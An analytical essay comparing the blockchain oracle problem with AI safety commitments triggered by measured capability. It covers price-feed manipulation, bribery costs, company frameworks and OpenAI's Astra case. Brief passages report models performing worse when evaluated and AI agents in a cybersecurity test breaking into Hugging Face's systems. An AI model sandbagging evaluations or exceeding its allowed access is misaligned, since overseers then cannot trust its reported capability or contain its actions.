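# The oracle problem in safety commitments triggered by measured AI capability

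## Why a binding commitment depends on who reports the measurement

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to take extra safety measures once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Inspecting a model doesn't reveal whether it has such an ability, so whether the promise takes effect depends on someone testing the model, interpreting the results and reporting a finding. Engineers who write self-executing contracts for blockchains met the same difficulty more than a decade ago and call it the oracle problem. Even if a contract executes exactly as written, it is only as trustworthy as the outside report it acts on.

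### Smart contracts and oracles

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, often thousands. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that carries out an agreement automatically once certain conditions hold. Collins's *Oracles*, a guide for developers on the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of Alice, who bets 20 ether (Ethereum's currency) on who will be the next US president. A smart contract can hold the stakes and pay the winner, but the election result is not on the ledger.

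Every computer in the network runs the same program and has to arrive at the same answer, because that is how the network agrees on what the ledger contains. If each computer looked up an exchange rate on a website, one that asked a second later could get a different figure, and the computers would no longer agree. Designers therefore restrict smart contracts to data already on the ledger, so a contract cannot fetch a result from a news site. An oracle is a service or person that reports an outside fact to a contract or rule that cannot observe the fact itself. It gets around the restriction by writing the fact to the ledger once, so that every computer reads the same value.

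This arrangement secures agreement about the value but doesn't ensure that the value is true. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, describes an early service that supplied cryptographic proof that data had reached the contract unaltered, but could not show that the data was true to begin with. Some oracles fail for technical reasons, such as bugs or tampering, and others because their operators have interests of their own. Manipulation of oracles has cost users of blockchain finance billions of dollars. Caldarelli thinks the underlying problem concerns knowledge more than engineering, which would explain why it has persisted despite so many software improvements.

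### If-then commitments

In AI safety, the corresponding rule is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated safety measure if a model is found to have a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea since 2023, wrote in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if necessary to ensure this. In one of his examples, X is the ability to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is an assurance that consumers can't easily get such help from the model.

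People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can accept the same commitment, which is much of its appeal. Those who expect the capability soon also expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little beyond some testing. They can agree to the commitment without resolving their disagreement, which is left for the people who measure the capability to settle.

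The threshold is the level of capability named in the commitment, usually in words. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire and gives an unusually detailed example, in which a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The trigger is the event that activates the duty, which may be a test result, a decision by a company's management or a formal declaration that the model has reached the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a deliberate buffer between the two, so that the duty begins when tests suggest that the threshold is near. The trigger and the threshold may also fail to coincide because somebody got the measurement wrong.

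### From the model to the action

After a developer trains a model, evaluators run a test on it and get a score. Someone must then judge whether that score means the model has reached the threshold, because the threshold is written in words and the score is a number. This step is easy to overlook. The judgement goes into a report, which the rule takes as its input, and the safety measure follows from the rule. The steps from test to report serve the same function as an oracle in a smart contract.

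A rule can be applied without error and still help very little. Suppose a developer signs a contract with the cloud company that serves its models to the public. The contract names a test of 100 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. If the reported score is 60 or higher, the cloud company's software blocks public access until outside specialists have approved the safeguards. The software only compares the reported score with 60, and it always does this correctly.

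The evaluators are short of time, so they run the model without web search and allow it one attempt per question. It gets 48 right, which is below the contract's threshold of 60, so the software opens access as the contract requires. Within weeks of the release, users have built a setup with search and several attempts per question. With that setup, the model would have got 71 right in the evaluation.

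A year later the developer tests a new model. Forty of the questions and their answers had appeared on a public website and ended up in its training data. The model reproduces all forty answers and gets 24 of the other sixty questions right, for a total of 64. Its success rate on the questions it had not seen is 40 percent, far below the mark. The software blocks the model anyway, and laboratories that wanted it for ordinary work wait months for protection against a danger it does not pose. An auditor who checked only whether the software had followed the contract would find nothing wrong in either year.

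Both errors are plausible. Karnofsky warns that a model that seems to lack a capability may show it after different prompting or fine-tuning, or with more tools, and that a model that seems to have one may be relying on brittle memorisation of similar tasks.

### Three questions about one number

Arguments about whether a commitment can depend on a score often confuse three questions: whether the score is correct, whether the reporter passed it on honestly, and whether it measures the danger the commitment is meant to address.

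A number is correct if it reflects what the model can do on the test under the conditions the commitment assumes. The 48 and the 64 were both wrong in this sense, though nobody lied. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes errors in both directions. Multiple-choice tests let models find the right answer by shortcuts, which inflates scores, while some models in experiments have performed worse when evaluated than in other settings.

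Even a sound measurement can be reported dishonestly. Suppose the evaluators had measured 71 and the developer had reported 48, or had run the test five times and passed on only the lowest result. An outsider would struggle to notice because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers don't disclose much of what they know about their models' performance on internal evaluations. Collins would call such a developer a centralised oracle, a single entity that controls the data and whose accuracy the recipient cannot confirm. He says a good oracle service lets each piece of information be traced to its provider, and lets the provider be rewarded or penalised for its quality. A developer that tests its own model easily meets the first condition, but the second is harder because an alarming result costs the developer money.

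Even a correct number, honestly reported, may be a poor guide to the danger. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, an essay from 2023, objects that the policies measure symptoms of a risk instead of the risk. A test covers one way a model might help somebody build a bioweapon, but the risk is that it helps in any way at all. The essay criticizes a threshold that refers to the majority of people with a life sciences degree. Without a stated limit on the risk itself, such as a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity, nobody can tell whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could now build a weapon. The criticism is fair, but no test directly yields a probability of that kind, so the rule would depend on one more estimate and on the person who makes it.

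Practical limits make the measurement a less direct test of the danger. The ideal experiment, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, would give determined novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they could produce and release a weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, evaluators may substitute laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in or, most commonly when Karnofsky wrote, questions about chemistry and biology that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier test is probably far from the threshold, but passing doesn't show whether a model is close, so such tests lose most of their value just as models become capable enough to worry about.

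The gap also appears outside weapons research. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Each question needs a different remedy. A better test does not prevent dishonest reporting. Cryptographic proof that a particular computation produced a particular score would certify the misleading 48 as readily as an accurate 71.

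### "Risks that we notice"

If-then commitments reached a wide audience with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections and when it would have to stop. In the forum debate that followed, one participant welcomed the conditional form, arguing that even people who think the risk is very small should be able to agree on warning signs. Another replied that commitments conditional on risks would be nice, but that commitments conditional on "risks that we notice" were "clearly inadequate". This critic argued that, without a fundamental advance in understanding, evaluations can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. A company whose tests find no danger may overestimate how safe it is.

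METR changed its wording to make a pause depend on seeing dangerous capabilities. It first wrote of pausing "if specific dangerous AI capabilities emerge". A month later, after feedback from readers, it wrote of halting development "in cases where we do see dangerous capabilities", and only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" It also said that nobody could be sure of building measures that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Karnofsky conceded the following year that it will probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a given model has a tripwire capability.

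Defenders replied that a rule need not classify every model correctly. One suggested that standards would provide much of the benefit if they returned "unsafe" in more than 90 percent of the cases that really were unsafe. A sceptic thought 90 percent too low, and added that a higher bar would require a longer pause. Simple arithmetic supports the view that 90 percent is too low. If each dangerous model has a 90 percent chance of being classified as unsafe, and the chances are independent, the probability of catching ten such models in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If the chance for each model is 99 percent, the probability of catching all ten rises to about 90 percent. Another participant conceded that properly calibrated standards would look too cautious to most people, which makes it hard to get companies to adopt them.

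Buffers help when tests understate a capability by an amount someone can estimate, but not when nobody thought to test for the danger, so the objection still holds in that case. An unconditional pause would avoid the objection because it doesn't depend on a measurement, but it would also remove the condition that made these commitments acceptable to people who see no danger yet.

### What "binding" can mean

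How much harm a bad report can do depends on how the commitment is enforced. Code is the strictest form of enforcement. A smart contract, or the access software in the invented example, acts on whatever input it receives before anyone can object. An ordinary contract lets the other party sue, and a judge can hear evidence that the report was false, though usually after the model has been released. A law can empower a regulator to demand records and punish false statements. A published policy is the loosest form, because its author can change it. Anthropic presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) as a public commitment to a framework "that will evolve over time".

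Most commitments still bind developers only loosely. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and report that most risk management initiatives are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to write some practices into law. METR suggested an exception that would let a developer keep scaling if it judged the risk from less careful rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, provided it said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* argues that such a clause voids the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the careful ones.

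A looser commitment has one advantage, which is that the company can set aside a result under its own policy if it discovers that the test questions leaked, whereas the cloud company's software would keep blocking the model. But the company can use the same discretion to dismiss a correct warning. A tighter commitment removes that discretion, which gives more power to whoever writes the report and makes a false report more valuable. Collins observes that paying a centralised oracle does not guarantee honesty, and that the problem grows with the value the contracts control.

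## How blockchain oracles work and how they have failed

Designers of smart contracts have spent more than a decade trying to make false reports impossible or unprofitable. Much of that work concerns prices, which lending services and exchanges on blockchains need constantly. Even with prices, some large losses occurred while the oracle was working as intended and reporting a figure that was accurate in a narrow sense.

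### From one feed to the median of many

The simplest design is a single feed, in which one operator copies a figure, such as an exchange's published price, to the ledger. This is cheap and fast, but it creates a single point of failure, as Beniiche points out in *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020).

Synthetix, a platform for trading tokens that track outside prices, ran its own price feed in 2019. The feed drew on several commercial data services and had a routine for discarding outliers. According to Synthetix, one morning in June one of the services began intermittently reporting a price for the Korean won that was 1,000 times too high. The routine should have discarded it, but an earlier, unnoticed outage had left only two services supplying that price. The oracle averaged the two, which gave a price about 500 times too high.

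While the error lasted, an automated trading program bought and sold the token that tracked the won, making more than $1 billion on paper in under an hour. Shome (2019), in *Synthetix Lost 37 Million sETH in an Oracle Attack*, put the loss at 37 million units of a token that tracks ether and said nobody could calculate its dollar value. Synthetix's chief technology officer stopped the feed by hand, which froze trading, and the program's owner agreed to reverse the trades in return for a bounty. The contracts executed correctly throughout. Synthetix recovered because a person could halt trading and the program's owner was willing to negotiate.

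A common remedy is to use many reporters and take the median, the middle figure when the reports are sorted. If seven reporters give the price of ether as $399, $400, $400, $401, $402, $402 and $403, the median is $401. If the last reporter sends $4,000 instead, the average jumps to about $915, but the median is still $401. It stays there even if the three highest reporters all send $4,000. The median becomes $4,000 only when a fourth reporter joins them.

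The median therefore tolerates any minority of bad reports, however extreme, but it can't correct an error that most reporters share. A network of reporters can also make ordinary mistakes. Synthetix later took prices from Chainlink, a large provider of feeds that combine many reporters, and Synthetix's *Update on XAG pricing incident* describes a wrong silver price that Chainlink published through human error.

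### The cost of corruption

When an oracle reports a median, an attacker also has a definite number of people to bribe. The cost of corruption is what an attacker would have to spend to make the oracle report falsely. The developers of UMA, another oracle service, assume that anyone can corrupt any blockchain oracle for a price, so a design is secure only while that price exceeds the profit from a false report.

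For a median of n reporters, where n is odd, the attacker needs (n + 1)/2 of them. Each reporter has put down a deposit d, which it forfeits if it is shown to have lied. An offer slightly above d will persuade a reporter that cares only about money, so the cost of corruption is about

C = d × (n + 1)/2

and the design holds only while C is greater than G, the gain from the false report. With seven reporters and deposits of $20,000, the attacker needs four bribes, or about $80,000. If a false price would earn $50,000, the attack loses money. If it would earn $500,000, the deposits are far too small.

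Reporters also have future income to lose. Chainlink calls this the future fee opportunity and treats it as an implicit deposit, which adds a term f to d. The formula further assumes that a false report always comes to light. If the chance of that is only q, a reporter who lies expects to lose q × (d + f), and the cost of corruption becomes

C = q × (d + f) × (n + 1)/2

If the same seven reporters have no future income and face a 5 percent chance of discovery, bribing four of them costs about $4,000 in total. The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the deposit because the formula multiplies the two.

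Chainlink's white paper proposes a way to make the cost of bribing reporters grow much faster than their total deposits. In its example, 100 reporters each deposit $20,000. In an ordinary scheme, an attacker could bribe a majority of 51 for a little over $1 million. Under the proposal, every reporter gets a turn, in random order, to raise an alarm after each report. An alarm sends the question to a slower and more expensive second panel. If the panel finds that the majority lied, the alarm-raiser with the highest priority collects all the liars' deposits, which come to at least 51 × $20,000. The attacker must outbid that reward for all 100 reporters, since anyone without a large enough bribe would raise the alarm and take it. For n reporters who each deposit d, the budget needed rises to roughly d × n²/2, which is $100 million in this example and would be $900 million with 300 reporters.

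This effect comes from giving the whole reward to one reporter. If the reporters who raised the alarm shared the deposits, each could expect only about $20,000, and the attacker could bribe each of them for little more than that. But the calculation assumes a second panel that can't be corrupted and always finds the right answer. Chainlink compares this panel to an appeals court and suggests staffing it with the longest-serving and most reliable operators. That is a sensible choice, but the system still has to rely on the second panel to report the truth, so the oracle problem remains at that level.

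The attacker's potential profit, the other side of the inequality, is no easier to establish. An older version of UMA's design adds up the most that an attacker could extract from each contract that uses the oracle, and aims to keep the price of 51 percent of the voting tokens above that total. The sum has to include every contract, but some contracts use UMA's answers without registering, which UMA lists as an open problem. Chainlink argues that an attacker can rarely take everything a contract holds. If an attacker can take only a tenth of a $1 billion contract, the oracle needs to withstand an attacker with a budget of $100 million.

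### Proof of where a number came from

Secure hardware prevents an oracle's operator from altering the data, so an attacker gains less by bribing the operator. In *Town Crier*, Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues built such an oracle using a feature of Intel processors that runs a program in an enclave, a sealed region that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with.

A contract sends its request to Town Crier's contract on the ledger. An ordinary program on Town Crier's server picks up the request and passes it to the enclave, which opens an encrypted connection to the website, extracts the figure and signs it. The ordinary program then writes the signed figure to the ledger. The processor also signs a statement identifying the code running in the enclave, which users can compare with the published code. A dishonest operator can delay or block a report but cannot produce a false one with a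 valid signature.

Town Crier's signature certifies that a named website served particular data during a particular period. Users still have to trust Intel's hardware, the published code and the website itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the majority answer from several websites or several machines in case one fails. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) distinguishes failures where the data is wrong at the source from failures that occur on the way to the contract. Town Crier addresses the second kind, but an attacker who can influence the source does not need to tamper with the transmission.

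### Moving the source

Many lending services on blockchains accept one cryptocurrency as security for a loan in another, and they rely on an oracle to value the security. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) gives a simplified example of how an attacker can exploit this reliance. Ether trades at $400, and a service lends up to two thirds of the value of a customer's deposit, so 375 ether support a loan of $100,000. The attacker spends $2 million on ether at the one exchange the service uses for its price, driving the price there to $1,733. The same 375 ether now support a loan of $433,333. The attacker takes the loan, sells the purchased ether back and never repays. The attacker loses the deposit, worth $150,000 at the original price, but still makes a profit of about $283,000. Because the attacker can bundle all the steps into a single transaction, nobody else has time to trade against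 the false price.

In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg did something similar on a much larger scale to Mango Markets, an exchange and lending service run by smart contracts. According to *Judge Overturns Convictions in Mango Markets Exploiter's Crypto Fraud Case*, he used massive trades to push up the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, by more than 1,000 percent in 20 minutes. He then borrowed and withdrew $110 million in other cryptocurrencies against the token at its inflated price, which was real in the sense that people had traded at it.

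That distinction mattered in court. According to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, prosecutors charged Eisenberg in January 2023, and a jury convicted him in April 2024. The Justice Department announced guilty verdicts for commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the government had not sufficiently linked the trading to New York, where it brought the case, and had not proved the false statement that a wire fraud conviction requires. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department could decide whether to prosecute the two vacated charges again.

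The court threw out two of the three convictions because the trial was held in the wrong venue, so the ruling did not declare such trading lawful. But its decision on wire fraud exposed a gap that any rule based on reports could share. A ban on false statements may not cover someone who changes the thing being measured and lets the oracle report it accurately.

The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that attackers took $386.2 million in 41 oracle manipulations during 2022, according to OODA Loop. QuillAudits' *Oracle Failures in DeFi* also reports 41 attacks but gives a total of $403.2 million. Mango's $110 million would be more than a quarter of either figure. Attackers usually targeted tokens that few people traded, because a modest purchase moves their price a long way.

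Even without proven manipulation, a price feed that accurately records trades on one exchange can cause losses if those trades are a poor guide to what an asset is worth. In November 2020, DAI, a token designed to stay at one dollar, briefly rose to around $1.30 on Coinbase, the exchange that supplied prices to the lending service Compound. This was well above its price in most of the market. Customers who had borrowed DAI suddenly owed about 30 percent more by Compound's calculation. For example, a customer who owed 100 DAI, had deposited $150 of other assets, and had to keep the deposit at 125 percent of the debt or more would be in breach once DAI passed $1.20. Compound's contracts let other users repay such debts and take the deposits at a discount, and those users closed out loans worth tens of millions of dollars before the price fell back.

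One defence is to average the price over time. If DAI trades at $1.00 for 55 minutes and $1.30 for five, its average for the hour is $1.025, and the customer in the example keeps the deposit. But a lasting change also takes an hour to show up fully, so a service that lends against a collapsing asset will overvalue it for most of that time. Park and colleagues attribute an April 2022 attack on another lender, Inverse Finance, to an averaging period that was too short. They also cite research showing that attackers can lower the cost of manipulating even a long average by colluding with the people who add transactions to the ledger. Caldarelli's more basic reservation is that an average isn't necessarily the true value, nor is an outlier necessarily wrong.

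### Voting on the expected answer

No exchange publishes the answer to a question such as whether two governments have reached an agreement, so somebody has to judge. In *SchellingCoin*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), who had devised Ethereum, proposed a way to get honest judgements from strangers. He took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Buterin imagines two prisoners in separate rooms who will go free if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people would pick 100,000, because it stands out from numbers like 59,049 and 76,241 and each prisoner expects the other to notice this. Such an answer is called a Schelling point. Buterin claims that when many people have to give the same answer to a factual question, the true answer stands out in the same way.

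Participants first submit a scrambled version of their answer, which commits them to it without letting others copy it. They then reveal their answers, and the contract checks each one against its scrambled version. It sorts the valid answers, takes the median, and pays everyone whose answer fell in the middle half. The contract rewards agreement, so nobody needs to know the true answer to make the payments.

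Buterin saw that this scheme could fail if enough participants coordinated on something other than the truth. A group with more than half the votes can set the median to any value. A group with 49 percent could announce a false answer in advance, and others might follow for fear of ending up in the minority. He also worried about small distortions. If most voters would gain from a slightly higher price, each may report a slightly higher number while staying within the middle half of the answers. He suggested either asking a more precise question or rounding the answer so coarsely that small distortions make no difference. He also suggested choosing voters whose interests conflict.

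The following year Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described a more serious problem, which Andrew Miller had discovered. Voters answer a yes-or-no question and receive a reward P if they side with the majority. The true answer is no. An attacker promises to pay anyone who votes yes slightly more than P, but only if the majority votes no. If P is $10 and the extra amount, epsilon, is $1, a voter faces these payments:

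| | You vote no (true) | You vote yes (false) |
|---|---|---|
| The majority votes no | $10 | $11 from the attacker |
| The majority votes yes | $0 | $10 |

Voting yes pays better whatever the others do, because the attacker has agreed to cover a yes voter's loss if the attack fails. If everyone reasons this way, the majority votes yes and the attacker pays nothing, since the bribe is due only if yes loses. The promise has to be credible, but a smart contract can guarantee it.

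Large deposits help because, if voters in the minority lose their deposits in a close vote, the attacker has to promise more than the deposit instead of more than a single reward. An attacker with enough capital to make that promise credible could still win without spending it. Buterin also considered having honest voters coordinate so that just under half of them collect the bribe while the truth still wins. This fails because each voter assigned to vote for the truth would do better by switching.

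It is less clear how much the attack matters in practice. Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on its ledger has the same weakness and has survived, possibly because enough participants are not purely selfish. A contributor to the forum thread *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argued that even the basic scheme might be somewhat resistant. But Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, found that spreading power among many small participants can make a majority cheaper to buy. Each small participant knows that one vote hardly affects the outcome and that other people will bear most of the damage, so a small bribe is enough. Newman's result shows that whether more reporters raise the cost of an attack, as they always did in the formula for the median, depends on what each reporter stands to lose personally.

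### Answers that stand unless someone objects

UMA's current system avoids voting in nearly every case. UMA calls it an optimistic oracle because it accepts an answer as correct unless somebody challenges it. A customer posts a question with instructions for settling it, a reward, the required bond size and a challenge period. Anyone may propose an answer by putting up the bond. If nobody challenges the answer in time, the proposer gets the bond back with the reward. A challenger must also put up a bond, and whoever turns out to be wrong loses theirs, with part of it going to the other side.

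Disputes go to holders who have locked up their UMA tokens. They have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 to reveal them, and an answer needs 65 percent of the locked tokens to win. Holders who vote for a losing answer or don't vote lose some of their tokens to those who voted for the winning one. UMA reports that 99.8 percent of requests settle without a vote. Withdrawing locked tokens takes a week, and UMA expects that a corrupt verdict would make the token's price fall sharply before the culprits could sell, which is a further deterrent.

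That deterrent works best when everyone can see that a verdict is false. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle billions of dollars in trades (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). In March 2025, Polymarket users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. UMA's voters settled the question as yes, although the two governments had not signed a deal. Traders accused a large token holder, who by their count had cast about a quarter of the votes, of forcing the result through for profit. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its own clarification of the question but refused refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned.

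A quarter of the votes is well short of 65 percent, but voters lose tokens for being in the minority, so anyone who expected a large holder to carry the vote had a reason to vote the same way, much as Buterin had feared with his 49 percent group. The question was also ambiguous. "Agree" can mean a signature or an announcement that terms are settled, and a verdict that people can defend as one reading needn't damage the token's price. Whatever the voters' motives, UMA estimates the cost of corruption on the assumption that an attacker has to buy enough tokens to decide the vote alone.

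Kota reports the claim, known as the oracle trilemma, that no blockchain oracle can maximise scalability, decentralisation and truthfulness at once. Existing designs fit this claim loosely. Chainlink's feeds handle enormous volumes but suit structured data such as prices better than disputed questions. Kalshi, a regulated rival of Polymarket, has its own staff settle questions reliably, but everyone must trust a single company. UMA spreads the decision among many people, but its disputes take days. The trilemma is a useful description of these trade-offs, but an impossibility theorem would need exact definitions of the three properties, and truthfulness is hard to define for a question like the one about Ukraine.

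### Where a capability score differs from a price

A score from a dangerous-capability evaluation plays the same role as a price in a lending contract, and each of these failures has a plausible counterpart. A safety rule that relies on one testing pipeline is vulnerable to a fault like the one at Synthetix. A developer could alter the thing a test measures and then report the result accurately, just as Mango's oracle accurately reported a manipulated price. A model may score low in one test setup and do much better in the conditions users create, just as DAI's price on Coinbase was real but unrepresentative. People with a stake in the outcome can interpret a threshold written in words to suit themselves, as they could with the word "agree".

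The party that reports data to a blockchain often has an interest in what the data show. Caldarelli studied an Italian dairy company that recorded the origin of its cheese on a blockchain. The company controlled all the data about its own products, and he thought it unlikely that a producer would voluntarily upload information that damaged its image. The project therefore covered only cheeses whose origin had been certified by an outside authority that the company could not control. An AI developer that tests its own models also controls the data about them and has a reason to withhold damaging results.

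Prices also have a protection that capability scores lack. Ether trades on many exchanges at once, and anyone can see the prices. If one exchange's price is too high, traders can profit by selling there and buying elsewhere, which usually brings the price back close to the others within minutes. Park and colleagues note that nobody observes the "true" price of ether, only a cluster of market prices. But a report far outside the cluster is easy to spot, and somebody earns money by correcting it. An outsider who suspects that a developer's private score is too low usually has no way to repeat the test and nothing to gain by trying.

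Price feeds also benefit from repetition. A feed that updates every minute produces 1,440 reports a day, enough to show whether a reporter is reliable and to average out a brief error. But a developer may run a full set of dangerous-capability tests only a few times a year, each time on a different model. Averaging this year's score with last year's would hide the increase that the rule is supposed to detect.

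Few organisations are competent to run these tests, which weakens the case for using the median of their results. With three evaluators, an attacker needs to corrupt only two. Chainlink's network has a similar shortage of reporters for minor cryptocurrencies, which Park and colleagues say reporters don't find attractive enough to cover, and attackers have exploited those markets. Adding evaluators who use similar methods may not help much. Kota had three language models settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi using identical evidence. The best single model was right 82.4 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised that only to 83.4 percent, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated before answering, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, as confident but mistaken models led others to abandon correct answers. Human evaluators who rely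 on the same questions and test setup could share errors in the same way.

The largest difference between a price oracle and a capability evaluation is that a false capability score is less likely to be discovered. A borrower who loses a deposit because of a bad price knows within the hour and complains. If a capability score is too low and the developer releases the model, the error may come to light only when somebody uses the model to cause serious harm. Years without an incident would not prove that the score was right, since perhaps nobody tried. If the score is too high and the rule blocks the release, nobody finds out what would have happened.

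Under the cost-of-corruption formula, the deposit needed to keep a reporter honest grows as exposure becomes less likely. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million a day from a new model but would have to wait 60 days to release it if it reached the threshold. A false low score would be worth $600 million to the developer. If the chance of exposure were 10 percent, the reporter would have to lose $6 billion on exposure for the expected loss to match that gain. At 1 percent, the figure would be $60 billion. No evaluator could post a deposit of that size. Reputation, professional ethics and criminal liability may deter false reports where deposits cannot, but they too deter less when exposure is unlikely.

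Safety commitments could still use parts of these systems, such as UMA's bonds and challenge periods, and secure hardware might certify which model took which test. But Chainlink's alarm and UMA's dispute process both end with somebody deciding what the right answer was. That person can check a disputed price against what other exchanges were charging at the time. The most direct way to check whether a model could guide a novice to a working weapon would be to have a novice try to build one with its help, and nobody can run that experiment.

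## Capability triggers in company policies, laws and contracts

The invented contract described earlier blocked any model that scored 60 or more on a named test. Published commitments rarely contain a number like that. AI companies' policies describe a dangerous capability in a sentence or two and leave executives to decide whether a model has it. Laws mostly require companies to write such policies and follow them.

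At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite METR's finding that, of twelve published policies, nine have capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

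### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each contain several thresholds. The table covers one from each.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on such targets given only a goal | Enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
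| Evidence | Tests by the company and outsiders, weighed in a written risk assessment | Capability tests and expert assessments | Early-warning tests, followed by a fuller review |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Duty | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Show internal reviewers that the safeguards are adequate before general release |
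| Who can amend it | The board, after consulting the trust that elects most of its members | The company | The company |

All three leave the decision to the company that built the model. They also leave a good deal to judgement, which in Anthropic's case was a deliberate change. The first version of the RSP, from 2023, prescribed details such as how much computing power to spend on bringing out a model's abilities and how large a safety margin to keep below a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or overstate old ones, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also thought the science was not mature enough for it to specify the size of the margin.

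Those are good reasons, but the change gives more influence to the people who interpret the evidence. The Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, makes judgement calls about what the policy means and proposes changes to it.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, several of which reworded a threshold. In May 2025, eight days before it began applying one of its security standards, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks that the standard had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't warrant protection against such people. That may well be right, but when the timing is so close, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet. The policy requires Anthropic to publish each new version by the day it takes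 effect and to list what changed, so outsiders can at least see the edits.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold in use

OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI had never placed a model at the Critical level until it tested Astra in the summer of 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It imposed stricter security controls, paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Uncertainty therefore triggered the duty before anybody had concluded that the model had reached that level. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommended this kind of buffer.

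OpenAI made the formal finding on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company reached it. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

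No score on these tests corresponds to the Critical level. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI's public account of the expert work describes a browser and an operating system. Someone had to judge that success against these two was good evidence of what Astra could do against others. That judgement looks reasonable, and it went against OpenAI's commercial interest, but another company with the same results could have asked for more evidence.

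The duty was also less automatic than it looks in the table. The policy calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. OpenAI also linked the pause to a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other work on Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and judged its safeguards sufficient on 1 September. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

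That was 27 days after the first warning. The trigger's effects included delays and monitoring that OpenAI estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. But the company that wanted to release the model also wrote the safeguard standard, tested the safeguards against it and declared that they had passed.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Earlier versions of the RSP also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

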